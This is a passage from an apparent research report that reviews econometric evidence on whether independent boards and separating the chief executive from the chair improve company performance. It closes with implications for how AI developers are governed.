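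An ordinary regression that ignores ηᵢ does not separate the effect of a board from the difference between sound and troubled companies. A fixed-effects regression removes ηᵢ by subtracting each company's average from its figures, so it compares each company only with itself at other times. This works if the differences in soundness are permanent and some companies change their boards. It does not remove differences that change over time, such as a chief executive getting better at the job.

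Fixed effects also require that unexpectedly good or bad performance not influence the later makeup of the board, but in the bargaining model it does. Suppose two companies normally earn 10, both start with 60% independent directors, and boards have no effect.

| | Earnings, year 1 | Independent share, year 1 | Earnings, year 2 | Independent share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky company | 12 | 60% | 10 | 50% |
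| Unlucky company | 8 | 60% | 10 | 70% |

Because of its good year, the lucky company's chief executive gets a friendlier, less independent board, and earnings then fall back to normal. The unlucky company adds independent directors after its bad year, and its earnings then rise back to normal. Within each company, earnings are 2 points higher when board independence is 10 percentage points higher. The fixed-effects regression therefore shows an effect of board independence, although earnings changed only because the good or bad luck ended.

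If good results reduce independence, fixed effects make independent boards look better than they are, while ordinary regressions tend to make them look worse because companies with weak managers tend to have more independent boards. As this would predict, the estimated relation in Wintoki and colleagues' data changed from negative to positive when they switched from an ordinary regression to fixed effects. The error from fixed effects shrinks as the number of periods grows, but studies of boards often cover only a few. Their data covered seven periods, two years apart.

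### Instrumental variables

Another approach is to find an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that changes the board but has no other connection with performance. Wintoki and colleagues mention a study of family firms in Denmark, where a family member was more likely to take over if the first-born child was a boy. If the child's sex affects the firm only through who takes over, researchers can use it to estimate the effect of family succession. Instruments this convincing are rare in research on corporate governance.

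In the simplest case, the estimate is a ratio. Suppose that companies with some feature have a share of independent directors 10 percentage points higher than other companies, and earn 0.3 more. If the feature is a valid instrument, the estimated effect of each additional percentage point on earnings is 0.3 divided by 10, or 0.03.

This holds only if the instrument shifts the board and affects earnings only through the board. Suppose it also raises earnings by 0.1 in some other way. The estimate is then off by 0.01 per point if the instrument shifts the board by 10 points, but by 0.1 per point if it shifts the board by only 1. An instrument that barely shifts the board is called weak, and even a small flaw in it can ruin the estimate. A weak instrument also magnifies chance differences in earnings.

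### Using a company's past as an instrument

Dynamic panel GMM, where GMM stands for generalized method of moments, takes its instruments from the company's own history. Wintoki and colleagues start by adding past performance to the panel equation, because it influences both the present board and present performance. They then take the change in everything since the previous observation, written Δ, which removes ηᵢ:

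Δyᵢₜ = κ₁Δyᵢₜ₋₁ + κ₂Δyᵢₜ₋₂ + βΔXᵢₜ + γΔZᵢₜ + Δεᵢₜ

Differencing alone does not solve the problem, because the change in the board includes today's board, which responded to the last period's surprise, and that surprise is also part of Δεᵢₜ. The method therefore predicts the change in the board from older values of board structure, performance and other characteristics. Wintoki and colleagues used values from six and eight years earlier. The program then finds the β that brings the correlation between these old values and the unexplained part of performance as close to zero as possible. Wintoki and colleagues also used a fuller version, which adds the original, undifferenced equation and uses past changes as its instruments. This version requires that the connection between a company's permanent traits and its board stays the same over time.

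Old values are used as instruments because a company that chose its board in 1995 could not have been responding to a surprise in 2001. But if a new rival had been gaining ground since 1994, and no variable in the data recorded this, the rival could have influenced the 1995 board and also reduced profits in 2001. The old board would then not be a valid instrument. The method therefore requires researchers to include every changing factor that affects both boards and performance. Wintoki and colleagues admit that this is unlikely to be strictly true.

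Researchers usually run two tests with this method. The AR(2) test checks for a correlation between changes in the surprises two periods apart, which would suggest that the equation has left out some of the influence of the past. The Hansen test is possible because there are more instruments than the method needs. Valid instruments should all give roughly the same answer, so strong disagreement suggests that some are invalid.

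Neither test is very powerful. Wintoki and colleagues simulated data with a hidden factor that changed over time and biased the results. With 1,000 companies, each test failed to detect an error of about 12% in the estimate at least 90% of the time. The AR(2) test hardly ever detected even errors close to 90%. The Hansen test did better, but it detected an error of 50% in only about 40% of cases, rising to about 70% with twice as many companies.

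Endogeneity is a correlation with the error term, which nobody can observe. Roberts and Whited therefore conclude that no statistical test can establish that a study has eliminated endogeneity.

The method's other main difficulty is weak instruments. Older values are less likely to be connected with today's surprises, but they also predict today's board changes less well. Many boards hardly change from year to year, which leaves little to predict. Wintoki and colleagues concluded that weak instruments did not drive their own results, but warned that they could matter in other settings. They still prefer the method to ordinary or fixed-effects regressions when past performance shapes boards, because those regressions are also vulnerable to hidden factors and usually come with no tests.

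### Event studies

An event study uses the stock market's reaction to news about a board. Suppose a company announces a new independent director and its shares rise by 1.5% that day. If the market's movement would normally have raised them by 1%, the remaining 0.5% is the abnormal return, which researchers attribute to the announcement. Because the comparison covers one company over a day or two, most of the company's lasting characteristics stay the same and so cannot explain the abnormal return.

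The news must surprise investors, and no other important news can arrive at the same time. If a change would add 1% to the company's value but investors already thought it 80% likely, the shares will rise by only 0.2% when it happens. Investors must also judge the change correctly, because the study measures what they expect rather than what the director later does.

Hermalin and Weisbach also argue that companies presumably change their boards in order to improve, so any unexpected change might raise the share price, whoever joins. A rise after an outsider is appointed would then not show that outsiders are better than insiders. Share prices have a further limitation as a measure of safety, because they reflect an accident only to the extent that the company's owners expect to pay for it. If a director prevented harm to people who could never have sued the company, the share price might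 not move at all.

### Changes that companies did not choose

Wintoki and colleagues regard natural experiments, where they exist, as the best evidence. Examples are a law that forces companies to change their boards, or the sudden death of a director. The board change must be unrelated to the company's prospects and must not bring other changes with it.

Researchers usually study the effect of a new board rule with a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a new rule requires a majority of independent directors. Earnings rise from 8 to 11 at companies that have to change their boards, and from 9 to 11 at companies that already complied. The first group gained 3 and the second gained 2, so the estimated effect is 1. The groups can start at different levels because the method compares only their changes.

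The comparison assumes that the affected companies would also have gained 2 without the rule, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but they cannot observe how the affected companies would have done without the rule. The assumption could fail if, as the bargaining model suggests, these companies had few independent directors because they had recently done well. Their earnings might then have been due to fall back anyway, and the comparison would make the reform look worse than it was.

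The US stock exchanges' rule requiring a majority of independent directors shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a single change. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed new accounting duties at about the same time. If those duties cost more for the companies that also had to change their boards, a simple comparison would count the extra cost as an effect of independence. And since most of those companies complied by adding co-opted directors, a study of the rule measures the effect of adding that kind of independent director.

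A rule that forces companies to change their boards also provides evidence mainly about those that had chosen a different structure. If they had good reasons for their old boards, the rule may hurt them, even though the same change would help a company that wanted it. An average across all the affected companies could hide both effects.

### When reforms come at different times

Countries or stock exchanges often adopt a reform in different years, which gives researchers several before-and-after comparisons. But the usual regression can then produce badly wrong estimates, because some of its comparisons use companies that have already reformed as the control group.

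Suppose two companies would each keep earning 10 without reform. A reform adds 2 in its first year and a total of 6 by its second, perhaps because new directors need time to learn the business. One company reforms in year 2 and the other in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reformer | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late reformer | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early reformer gains 2 and the late one, still unreformed, gains nothing, so the difference is +2, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, the late reformer gains 2, but the early one gains 4 as its own reform takes full effect. Using the early reformer as the control gives 2 − 4 = −2, so the late reform appears to have done harm.

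In this example, a standard regression with fixed effects for companies and years gives these two comparisons equal weight, so its estimate is exactly zero even though the reform raised earnings at both companies. With more companies and dates, the weights would differ, but the same error can remain and may even reverse the sign of the result.

The problem would disappear if the reform immediately had the same effect on every company and that effect never changed. The early reformer would then stay at 12 in year 3, and both comparisons would give +2. Board reforms are unlikely to work this way, because directors usually join a few at a time.

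Newer estimators avoid the error by using as controls only companies that have not yet reformed or never do. They still rely on the parallel-trends assumption, and they cannot estimate an effect once every company has reformed. Here they would recover the +2 for year 2 but could not estimate an effect for year 3, because both companies have reformed by then.

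## Do independent boards improve company performance?

Simple comparisons have rarely shown that companies with more independent boards earn more. Hermalin and Weisbach surveyed the research up to 2003 and concluded that board makeup was unrelated to company performance. Economists have since tried harder to separate the effect of board independence from the reasons a company chose its board, and their estimates of that effect range from harmful to helpful.

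### Early correlations

Wintoki and colleagues list seven earlier studies of board independence and company performance. Two, which covered 134 and 153 companies in the 1970s and early 1980s, found no relation between them. Three studies of 486 to 934 companies, using data from 1988 to 1993, found that companies with more independent boards did worse. Yermack's study of 452 companies found a negative relation in an ordinary regression and a positive one with fixed effects. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found a negative relation among companies that spent heavily on research and development.

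Reverse causation probably explains much of these negative results. Graham, Kim and Leary found, in data from 1920 to 2011, that companies added independent directors when they were in difficulty and insiders after years of success. *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* (Masulis, 2020) adds that lenders sometimes insist on more independent directors when a company has broken the terms of a loan.

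The correlation has also changed over time. *Board independence and operating performance* (Cavaco, Challe and colleagues, 2014) describes work by Bhagat and Bolton in which independence went with lower profits from 1998 to 2001 but higher profits from 2003 to 2007. This change has two possible explanations, and the correlation fits both. The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms may have made directors more effective, or many companies may have added independent directors because of the new rules rather than poor results, so that independence was no longer a sign of trouble.

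### One set of companies, four answers

Wintoki and colleagues had far more data than the earlier researchers, covering 6,034 US companies, large and small, every second year from 1991 to 2003. They counted any director who was not an employee as independent. This definition is looser than the stock exchanges' and would include, for example, the company's own lawyer. The average share of such directors rose from 63% to 71% over the period.

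The main measure of performance was return on assets, a year's operating income divided by the company's assets. At the 2003 average of 8%, a company with $100 million in assets earned $8 million. The table shows what each method implies for a company whose share of outside directors is 10 percentage points higher, which is slightly less than one seat on the average board of eight.

| Method | Estimated change in return on assets, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
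|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.27 | −0.41 to −0.12 |
| Fixed effects | +0.20 | +0.04 to +0.36 |
| Ordinary regression with past performance added | +0.06 | −0.08 to +0.21 |
| Dynamic panel GMM | −0.11 | −1.6 to +1.4 |

Wintoki and colleagues published t-statistics, which compare each estimate with its margin of error. The intervals in the table are calculated from those t-statistics. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, if the method's assumptions hold.

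The first two methods give statistically significant results with opposite signs for the same companies, so a researcher who used only one could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect. Adding past performance to the ordinary regression made the negative relation disappear and raised the share of the variation in profits that the regression explained from 27% to 41%. Much of the board's apparent effect seems to have reflected the company's past performance.

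Dynamic panel GMM controls for both a company's past performance and its permanent traits. Using this method, Wintoki and colleagues concluded that board structure had no causal relation to current performance.

### Finding no effect and ruling one out

That conclusion leaves open the possibility that independent directors affect profits, because the interval for the GMM estimate runs from −1.6 to +1.4 percentage points. For the company earning $8 million, one more outside director might therefore lower annual operating income by as much as $1.6 million or raise it by as much as $1.4 million, a 17% increase that most shareholders would welcome.

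The interval is wide because the method uses only the part of a board change that old data can predict. Wintoki and colleagues' instruments explained less than 4% of the variation in changes in board independence. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as much data, or about 24,000 companies, far more than are listed on US stock exchanges.

They also produced a much narrower estimate by relating performance to the board of two years earlier, using a version of fixed effects that corrects for the influence of past performance on boards. The estimated change for a 10-point increase in the share of outside directors is +0.05 percentage points, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.27. That would rule out a gain of more than about $270,000 a year for the same company. But the correction works only if no unmeasured factor that changed over time affected both the earlier board and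 the later profits. So the data can support a precise answer only under stronger assumptions than the wider estimate needs.

An average near zero could also reflect gains at some companies and losses at others. In France, though, the average was not close to zero. Cavaco and colleagues applied dynamic panel GMM to French listed companies and found lower profits at those with a larger share of independent directors. They took their classification of directors from Proxinvest, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, not from the companies themselves.

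Cavaco and colleagues then compared the same people in different roles, using directors who counted as independent on one board but not on another. The relation stayed negative, which suggests that holding an independent seat is part of the problem, regardless of the director's ability. They explain this with the friendly-boards model, in which chief executives share less information with directors whose job is to monitor them. Their result still depends on the same assumption as the American one about hidden factors that change over time.

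### Boards that had to change

The US reforms of 2002 and 2003 forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already complied. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses this difference to estimate the effect of the added directors. It finds that performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard.

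An early draft of Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2007) sets out the method in detail. Of the 2,897 companies it covers, 36% did not have an audit committee made up only of independent directors in 2000, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later required. By 2005, these companies had raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others. Duchin and colleagues used whether a company already met the requirement in 2000 as an instrument for the change in its board.

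They judged the cost of information from the work of stock analysts. They took it to be high if few analysts followed the company, if forecasts of its earnings were far off, or if the analysts disagreed with each other. The draft gives these estimates for a 10-point increase in the share of outside directors, though the published figures may differ:

| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Total stock return, 2000–2005 |
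|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 percentage points | +19% | +88 percentage points |
| High | −3.9 percentage points | −31% | −69 percentage points |

All six estimates are statistically significant. Without the split by information cost, the draft shows no clear effect on any of the three measures, because the gains and losses cancel out. That could be one reason so many earlier studies found no effect.

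The size of these effects is hard to believe. A single extra director would raise return on assets by almost 3 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 15%. The draft also estimates that, at companies with low information costs, a shift in board control from insiders to outsiders would raise stock returns over the five years by 387 percentage points.

With an ordinary regression, the effect on return on assets at companies with low information costs was only about a sixth as large. Duchin and colleagues may be right to attribute the difference to endogeneity in the ordinary regression. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's other duties could have distorted the instrumental estimate too, if they were especially expensive for companies that were both slow to reform and hard to understand. Masulis cites Atanasov and Black, who consider most evidence from instrumental variables suspect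 for this kind of reason. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, add that the affected companies had chosen their old boards, so they probably already differed from the rest.

The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The direction matches theory and was the same for all three measures of information cost. But the effect was weaker when Duchin and colleagues based the instrument on the stock exchanges' requirement that boards have an independent majority. The audit committee rule, a much narrower reform, may have mattered more.

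How hard it is to get information about a company may depend on its board. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2013) examines whether independent directors make a company more open or simply join companies that are open already. If they do increase openness, some of the harm at companies that are hard to understand might fade as the new directors demand better reporting.

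Companies had already worked out, to some extent, where independent directors were useful. In the draft by Duchin and colleagues, companies with high information costs had about 3 percentage points fewer independent directors than those with low costs. They consider this gap smaller than it would be if companies had chosen their boards purely to maximize value. By contrast, the research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) mainly supports the view that companies had suitable boards before the rules came in.

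That research also found that some companies made their boards look more independent by reclassifying directors. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by replacing insiders with outside directors who had ties to management. Where this happened, the recorded increase in independence was larger than the real one, so a small effect on profits might mean only that boards had changed little.

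### When a director dies

*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) studied how share prices in the United States reacted to the sudden deaths of directors from 1994 to 2007, using the deaths as a natural experiment. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), the study found 229 sudden deaths, 108 of them of independent directors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died, a loss of about $35 million for the average company in the study, which was worth $4 billion.

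*The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), an earlier version of the study with a slightly different sample, found no significant share price reaction when the director who died was an insider or an outsider with ties to the company. This suggests that investors were not simply reacting to the disruption that any director's death brings.

Independent directors might also just be more capable people. To check this, Nguyen and Nielsen used directors who were independent at one company but not at another. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a blog post about the study, reports a loss of about 5% in this test, and more if the current chief executive had not appointed the director. Cavaco and colleagues note that the test depends on only 30 deaths. A few unusual share price movements could therefore account for much of the increase from 0.85% to 5%.

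The average also seems to hide big differences between directors. Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful independent directors*, measured how well connected each independent director was in the social network of business. Share prices fell significantly when well-connected independent directors died, but not when others did. If investors are right, filling a quota with poorly connected but formally independent directors might add little value.

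The share-price reaction to a director's death is also weaker evidence about the value of independence than it appears. The company will usually replace an independent director with another one, so the board ends up about as independent as before. The fall in the share price measures how much worse investors expect the successor to be, plus the cost of the vacancy. If independent directors were very valuable but easy to replace, the price would hardly move. The price could also fall because the company had lost a rare expert, even if that person's independence was worth nothing.

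### The favorable reading

Masulis is much more positive about independent boards than Hermalin and Weisbach were in 2003. He agrees that the early research could not establish causes, but thinks newer study designs have shown benefits for shareholders. According to his summary of his survey, these include better company performance, more accurate financial statements and pay that depends more on results.

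Some of his evidence comes from directors who sit on several boards. When a crisis at one company takes up an independent director's time, performance declines at the other companies where that person is a director. Researchers found no such decline at companies the distracted director had ties to. This design is better than the study of deaths in one respect, because the director stays on the board and only their attention changes. Companies that share a director may also share customers or an industry, though, so some could have run into trouble together.

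Other studies use the local supply of directors as an instrument. Companies recruit many of their independent directors from executives who work nearby, so a company in an area with many other firms finds them more easily. Masulis, who co-wrote one of these studies with Anzhela and Diana Knyazeva, considers this one of the few credible instruments in the field because a company cannot control how many executives live around it. But a company does choose where to put its headquarters, and places with many executives also tend to have more skilled workers, investors and customers, any of which could raise profits without involving the board.

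Masulis also describes studies of governance reforms in many countries, which found that more independent boards and audit committees raised share values. Because countries reform in different years, these studies could contain the error shown in the example of the two reforming companies, unless they use one of the newer estimators.

His conclusion is compatible with Wintoki and colleagues finding no effect, because their GMM interval includes a substantial benefit. Much of the favorable evidence also concerns share prices rather than accounting profits. It is easier to show that independent directors are useful where companies wanted them than to show that a law should require them. *Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors*, a 2021 thesis from Copenhagen Business School, describes direct evidence on whether such mandates benefit shareholders as scant.

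### Dismissing a failing chief executive

The evidence is clearer on what boards do than on profits. Hermalin and Weisbach's survey found that a board's makeup was related to decisions about replacing the chief executive, acquisitions and executive pay, but not to company performance. Weisbach reported in 1988 that boards with more outsiders were more likely to respond to poor results by replacing the chief executive, and Bhagat and Bolton later found the same.

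Coles and colleagues have evidence that the link between poor results and a chief executive's dismissal is weaker when more of the directors joined after the chief executive took office. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of these "co-opted" directors weakened the link by about two-thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, but their pay did not depend more on results. Co-opted independent directors looked much like other co-opted directors in this respect. Once Coles and colleagues allowed for co-option, the ordinary measure of independence explained little about dismissals.

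Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, then used the 2002 listing reforms as a natural experiment, and found broadly similar results. Their measure of dismissal is rough. Companies often present a dismissal as a retirement, so the researchers counted every chief executive who left before 60 as forced out, though some must have left willingly.

Even if independent directors are better at removing bad chief executives, the effect on profits is hard to detect, partly because dismissals are rare. Suppose that one company in ten has a failing chief executive, and that a more independent board raises the chance of dismissing that person in a given year from 5% to 10%. This would add dismissals at one company in 200. Even if each one raised return on assets by 4 percentage points, the average across all companies would rise by only 0.02 points. The narrowest interval in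 Wintoki and colleagues' results extends about 0.15 points on either side of the estimate, so this effect would be too small to detect.

Some of the extra dismissals may also be unwise. Cavaco and colleagues note that outsiders who know little about the business may misjudge which chief executives are performing badly. A board that fires chief executives more readily after a bad year will sometimes fire a good one who was unlucky.

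The findings on dismissal are probably more relevant to safety than those on profit, because they suggest that some outside directors will act against the person who runs the company. But the directors in these studies were responding to poor financial results, which directors can see in the accounts and which shareholders want them to punish. A chief executive may take dangerous risks while reporting excellent financial results.

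### Outsiders and AI research

Duchin and colleagues studied ordinary listed companies, so extending their finding to AI developers is an inference. Information about an AI developer is probably hard for outsiders to get. Directors may most need the results of tests on unreleased models, which few outsiders could interpret even if they saw them. If the finding does carry over, adding outsiders who know little about AI would tend to hurt a developer's financial performance, or at best do nothing for it. The negative relation that Coles, Daniel and Naveen found among research-heavy companies is consistent with that.

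The measure works poorly for frontier AI developers. Dozens of analysts follow Alphabet and Microsoft and forecast their earnings fairly well, so the measure would rate both companies as easy to understand. But analyst coverage and forecast accuracy don't show whether a director could follow the research at Google DeepMind.

It is also unclear what the result would mean for safety, because poorly informed directors could lower profits in two ways. They might block a safe and profitable model, which would endanger no one. They might also miss the warning signs and approve a dangerous model, which would make an accident more likely.

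Most AI developers also aren't widely held, and this research applies best to companies that are. Masulis recommends studying widely held companies separately from those with a controlling shareholder, because boards do a different job when someone else can discipline management. Of the six developers described earlier, only Microsoft is clearly widely held.

If outside directors are ineffective because they know too little, it could help to appoint people who understand the technology, as OpenAI's Foundation has done with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Cavaco and colleagues' explanation suggests that expertise may not be enough, since a chief executive can withhold information from an expert as easily as from anyone else. Directors would also need a way to get test results without relying on the chief executive's goodwill, such as their own technical staff or a rule that the safety team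 reports to them directly before each release.

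## Does separating the chief executive from the chair help?

A board's chair shapes the agenda, runs the meetings, and influences the amount, quality and timing of the information directors get from management, according to Balsam, Puthenpurackal and Upadhyay's *The impact of an outside board chair on firm value* (2011). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO/Chair Leadership* (2026) reports that in 2025 the chief executive was also chair at 42% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and at 34% of those in the broader Russell 3000.

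### Grading your own homework

The main argument for separation is that chief executives should not lead the board that judges them. A chief executive who chairs the board can leave an awkward subject off the agenda, or put it last and let the meeting run out of time. *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, a draft study of large US companies, cites earlier findings that support this argument: chief executives who also chaired the board earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results.

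Defenders of combining the two roles worry that separation splits authority. Semadeni's *CEO-Board Chair Separation* quotes the management theorist Henri Fayol, who thought that a body with two heads was a monster and would struggle to survive. Decisions may take longer if two leaders have to agree. The board may also lose information. An outside chair knows less about the business than the chief executive does, and if the friendly-boards model is right, the chief executive might tell a tough chair less. In 2010, Goldman Sachs's directors opposed a shareholder proposal to split the roles, partly because they thought a single leader helped the board act quickly in a crisis.

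Some scholars think the dispute matters less than it used to. Listed US companies already need a majority of independent directors on their boards, and those directors must meet regularly without management.

### No consensus in the research

Krause, Semadeni and Cannella reviewed the research in 2014 and found no consensus on whether duality helps or hurts performance. Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan (2022), in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*, give this breakdown of the studies in the review:

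| Relation between duality and performance | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Positive | 16.7% |
| Negative | 16.7% |
| Positive only in some circumstances | 19.4% |
| Negative only in some circumstances | 13.9% |

The percentages would fit a total of 36 studies, with six clearly favoring duality and six clearly against it. A tally like this counts a weak study as much as a strong one. Rechner and Dalton's 1991 comparison, for example, favored separation, but Brickley, Coles and Jarrell noted in *Leadership structure* (1997) that it did not control for other factors that might affect both performance and the choice of chair. Krause and colleagues concluded that a legal requirement to separate the roles would be unwise. A 2023 review of 314 studies also found neither structure consistently better, according to *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (Harvard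 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

Reforms that told companies to separate the roles provide a more direct test. A British code of practice did so in 1992. Dahya and McConnell, as cited by Jayaraman and colleagues, found that companies improved after adopting the code because they added independent directors, and that separation itself had no effect. Fauver and others studied reforms in 41 countries and found no effect of separation on company value.

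The British code may still have changed how boards behaved. After it appeared, chief executives' jobs depended more on company results, mainly at the companies that adopted it. The American evidence on independent directors is also clearer on dismissals than on profits. But the code asked for both independent directors and a separate chair, so either could explain the change in dismissals.

### A title that chief executives earn

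Many American companies separate the roles only for a while. In this practice, known as passing the baton, a new chief executive starts under another chair, often the previous chief executive, and also becomes chair after proving able. In 2025, only 9 of the 353 new chief executives in the Russell 3000 also became chair when they were appointed.

Jayaraman and colleagues sorted 1,789 US companies, excluding banks and utilities, by how they assigned the two roles from 1995 to 2010. Of these, 745 always combined the roles, 356 always separated them, and 688 separated them temporarily, with a new chief executive later becoming chair as well. Data from a single year would group many of these 688 with the companies that never combine the roles. Chief executives without the chair had served for 4.7 years on average, compared with 9.9 years for those who held both positions. So comparing companies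 that separate the roles with those that combine them partly compares new chief executives with established ones.

Giving a chief executive the additional title of chair can also look harmful even if it has no effect. The promotion usually follows good results, which are often partly luck, so earnings may fall back afterwards anyway.

An earlier draft, *The Influence of Learning and Bargaining on CEO-Chair Duality* (2016), suggests that boards make a chief executive chair to help keep her. No contract can cover every future dispute over pay, so a talented chief executive may fear that the board will break its promises. Being chair gives her more bargaining power and so more reason to stay.

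To account for luck before a promotion, Jayaraman and colleagues compared baton-passing companies with similar companies that had also done well but always or never combined the roles. The baton-passing companies had better accounting performance for two years after the promotion and similar performance later. Their stock returns were similar for two years and then lower. The lower returns came from industries where companies are much alike, boards with a co-opted majority, and promotions before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Returns were not lower in more varied industries, where rivals are a poor benchmark and boards therefore have more to learn about a chief executive.

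Share prices rose by 1.31% when a company promoted its chief executive to chair within three years, but showed no clear change when the promotion came later. Boards without a co-opted majority also promoted faster than boards with one. Both findings suggest that many boards promote chief executives who have proved to be good, rather than because they are too weak to refuse. The later fall in stock returns at companies with co-opted boards suggests that some boards promote for other reasons.

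These results concern chief executives whom a board tried out first. They may not apply to founders, who often run both the company and the board from the start.

### Apprentices, departures and demotions

The effect of a separation may depend on how it happens. Semadeni and his co-author Ryan Krause studied 309 separations at S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2005, and divided them into three types:

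| Type | What happens | Number | Reversed the next year | Effect on later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | The chief executive stays on as chair and hands the top job to a successor | 201 | 28% | Almost none |
| Departure | The chief executive leaves, and two people take over the two roles | 77 | 17% | Almost none |
| Demotion | The chief executive keeps that job, but an independent director becomes chair | 31 | 10% | Good after poor results, bad after good ones |

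Activists usually want a demotion, which was by far the rarest type of separation. Semadeni reports that demotion reversed a company's annual stock return by 140%. If the shares had fallen by 4% in the year before, investors could expect a gain of roughly 6% in the year after. He concludes that companies that are doing well should not separate the roles.

The size of this effect is doubtful. If the same ratio held after good years, a company whose shares had risen by 30% would go on to lose 42%, which seems far too much for a change of chair. The estimate also comes from only 31 companies. A board willing to demote its chief executive may also change the company's strategy or cut costs, which could explain some of the recovery.

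After a chief executive left, companies were more likely to recombine the roles if the successor did well in the first year, and to keep a separate chair if the year went badly. Because of this selection, a researcher who compared these companies a few years later could find that those with a separate chair had done worse, even if separation had done no harm.

Reformers could seek separation by demotion at Microsoft and Meta, though Zuckerberg would have to consent at Meta. The term does not apply to companies that have had separate roles from the beginning.

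### Splitting the roles under pressure

*CEO and board chair roles* (Dey, Engel and Liu, 2011) studied companies that separated the roles under pressure from investors. Share prices reacted worse to these announcements, and the companies performed worse afterwards. The results were poorest at companies whose other characteristics suggested they would normally combine the roles. *To split CEO or not to. In M&A game* (2023), a blog post that reproduces a 2012 summary of the research, reports that the pressured companies' return on assets was 1.8% lower than at companies that switched without pressure and 3.4% lower than in a control group (presumably percentage points).

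Dey and colleagues read this as evidence that companies mostly choose the arrangement that suits them. But investors are more likely to press a company to split the roles if they expect trouble, and the company may then do badly whoever chairs its board. This explains the fall in share prices less well, because investors already knew about any public dispute. They might still have taken the board's agreeing to the split as a sign that the company's problems were worse than they had thought.

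Shareholders who press for a split are not always reacting to a poor record. Lisa Lindsley, who represented a major shareholder behind a proposal to split the roles at JPMorgan, told HuffPost that Dey had mischaracterized the shareholders' motives and that the proposal was not a referendum on the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The finding may not apply to such cases. It also covers only companies whose investors had enough influence to force a change, and investors at Meta and Anthropic lack that influence.

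Separations made under pressure may not last. *Chairman and CEO* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports that Bank of America and Disney split the roles after shareholder votes, but Bank of America recombined them five years later and Disney nine years later. In the sample it describes, 34% of companies made a supposedly permanent separation and then reversed it within the 20 years studied.

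### One leader when competition increases

*When Does CEO Duality Add Value?* uses the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States as a natural experiment. The agreement exposed some American companies to more competition, and it was a surprise because most Canadians who had a view opposed it. The draft covers 424 large US companies from 1984 to 1993, again without banks and utilities. It compares how Tobin's Q changed at companies that combined the roles in 1988 and at those that did not.

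For each percentage point of tariff on Canadian imports before the agreement, companies with combined roles gained about 5.3% in value relative to those with separate roles. The average tariff was 1.11%, which gives an average relative gain of about 6.0%. Nearly all of this gap came from a fall in value at companies with separate roles.

The agreement changed how much competition companies faced, but it did not change who chaired their boards. Companies had chosen their chairs themselves, so those with separate roles may have been more vulnerable to competition for other reasons. For example, some may have had a new chief executive still on probation. To check for this, the draft leaves out companies that changed their arrangement between 1984 and 1991, and the gap at companies that had tariff protection grows from 12% to 21%.

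The comparison also relies on few companies with separate roles. More than 80% of the sample combined the roles, leaving about 68 companies that separated them in 1988, and tariffs had probably protected only about 25 of these. Where tariffs were already zero, there was no significant difference between companies with combined and separate roles, so the result does not show that combining the roles adds 6.0% to the value of companies in general.

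AI developers face strong competition, which may make combining the roles of chief executive and chair more attractive to their shareholders. Investors do seem to see some advantage in it for companies of this kind. A 2009 rule change required US companies to explain their choice of leadership structure, and IE University's *CEO Duality* reports that share prices reacted well when small, high-growth or high-tech companies gave "unified leadership" as their reason for combining the roles. But fast decisions under competition are valuable to shareholders partly because they get products out before rivals do, and a developer that hurries a model out may also have less time to test it.

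According to the Harvard Law School Forum article on tenure, combining the roles of chief executive and chair is more of a problem at complex, fast-changing companies with weak disclosure, but can work well during rapid growth. Most frontier AI developers are complex, fast-changing and growing rapidly, so this advice can support either combining or separating the roles.

### Duality as a recruiting tool

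Duality might weaken oversight but help companies hire better chief executives, and the two effects could cancel out. Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin (2016), in *Competition for Managers and Corporate Governance*, tested this idea on 1,783 US companies from 1996 to 2013. In a simple comparison, duality had no significant relation to return on assets. When they accounted for the years in which a company changed its chief executive, duality was associated with a return on assets 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 5.8%.

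They conclude that the relation is positive around a change of chief executive and negative at other times. But they did not estimate the positive relation directly, and their figures have a simpler explanation. Return on assets was about 2 points lower in years when the chief executive changed, and new chief executives seldom chair the board. A comparison that does not adjust for those years makes duality look better than it is, because it attributes some of their poor results to separation.

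The better evidence for the recruiting argument is that companies were 13.6 percentage points more likely to move to duality when they hired a more able chief executive than when they hired a less able one. The difference was larger when the successor was not an internal heir. Acharya and colleagues measured ability by how efficiently a company turned its resources into revenue. Their evidence for a negative effect of duality is weaker, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself.

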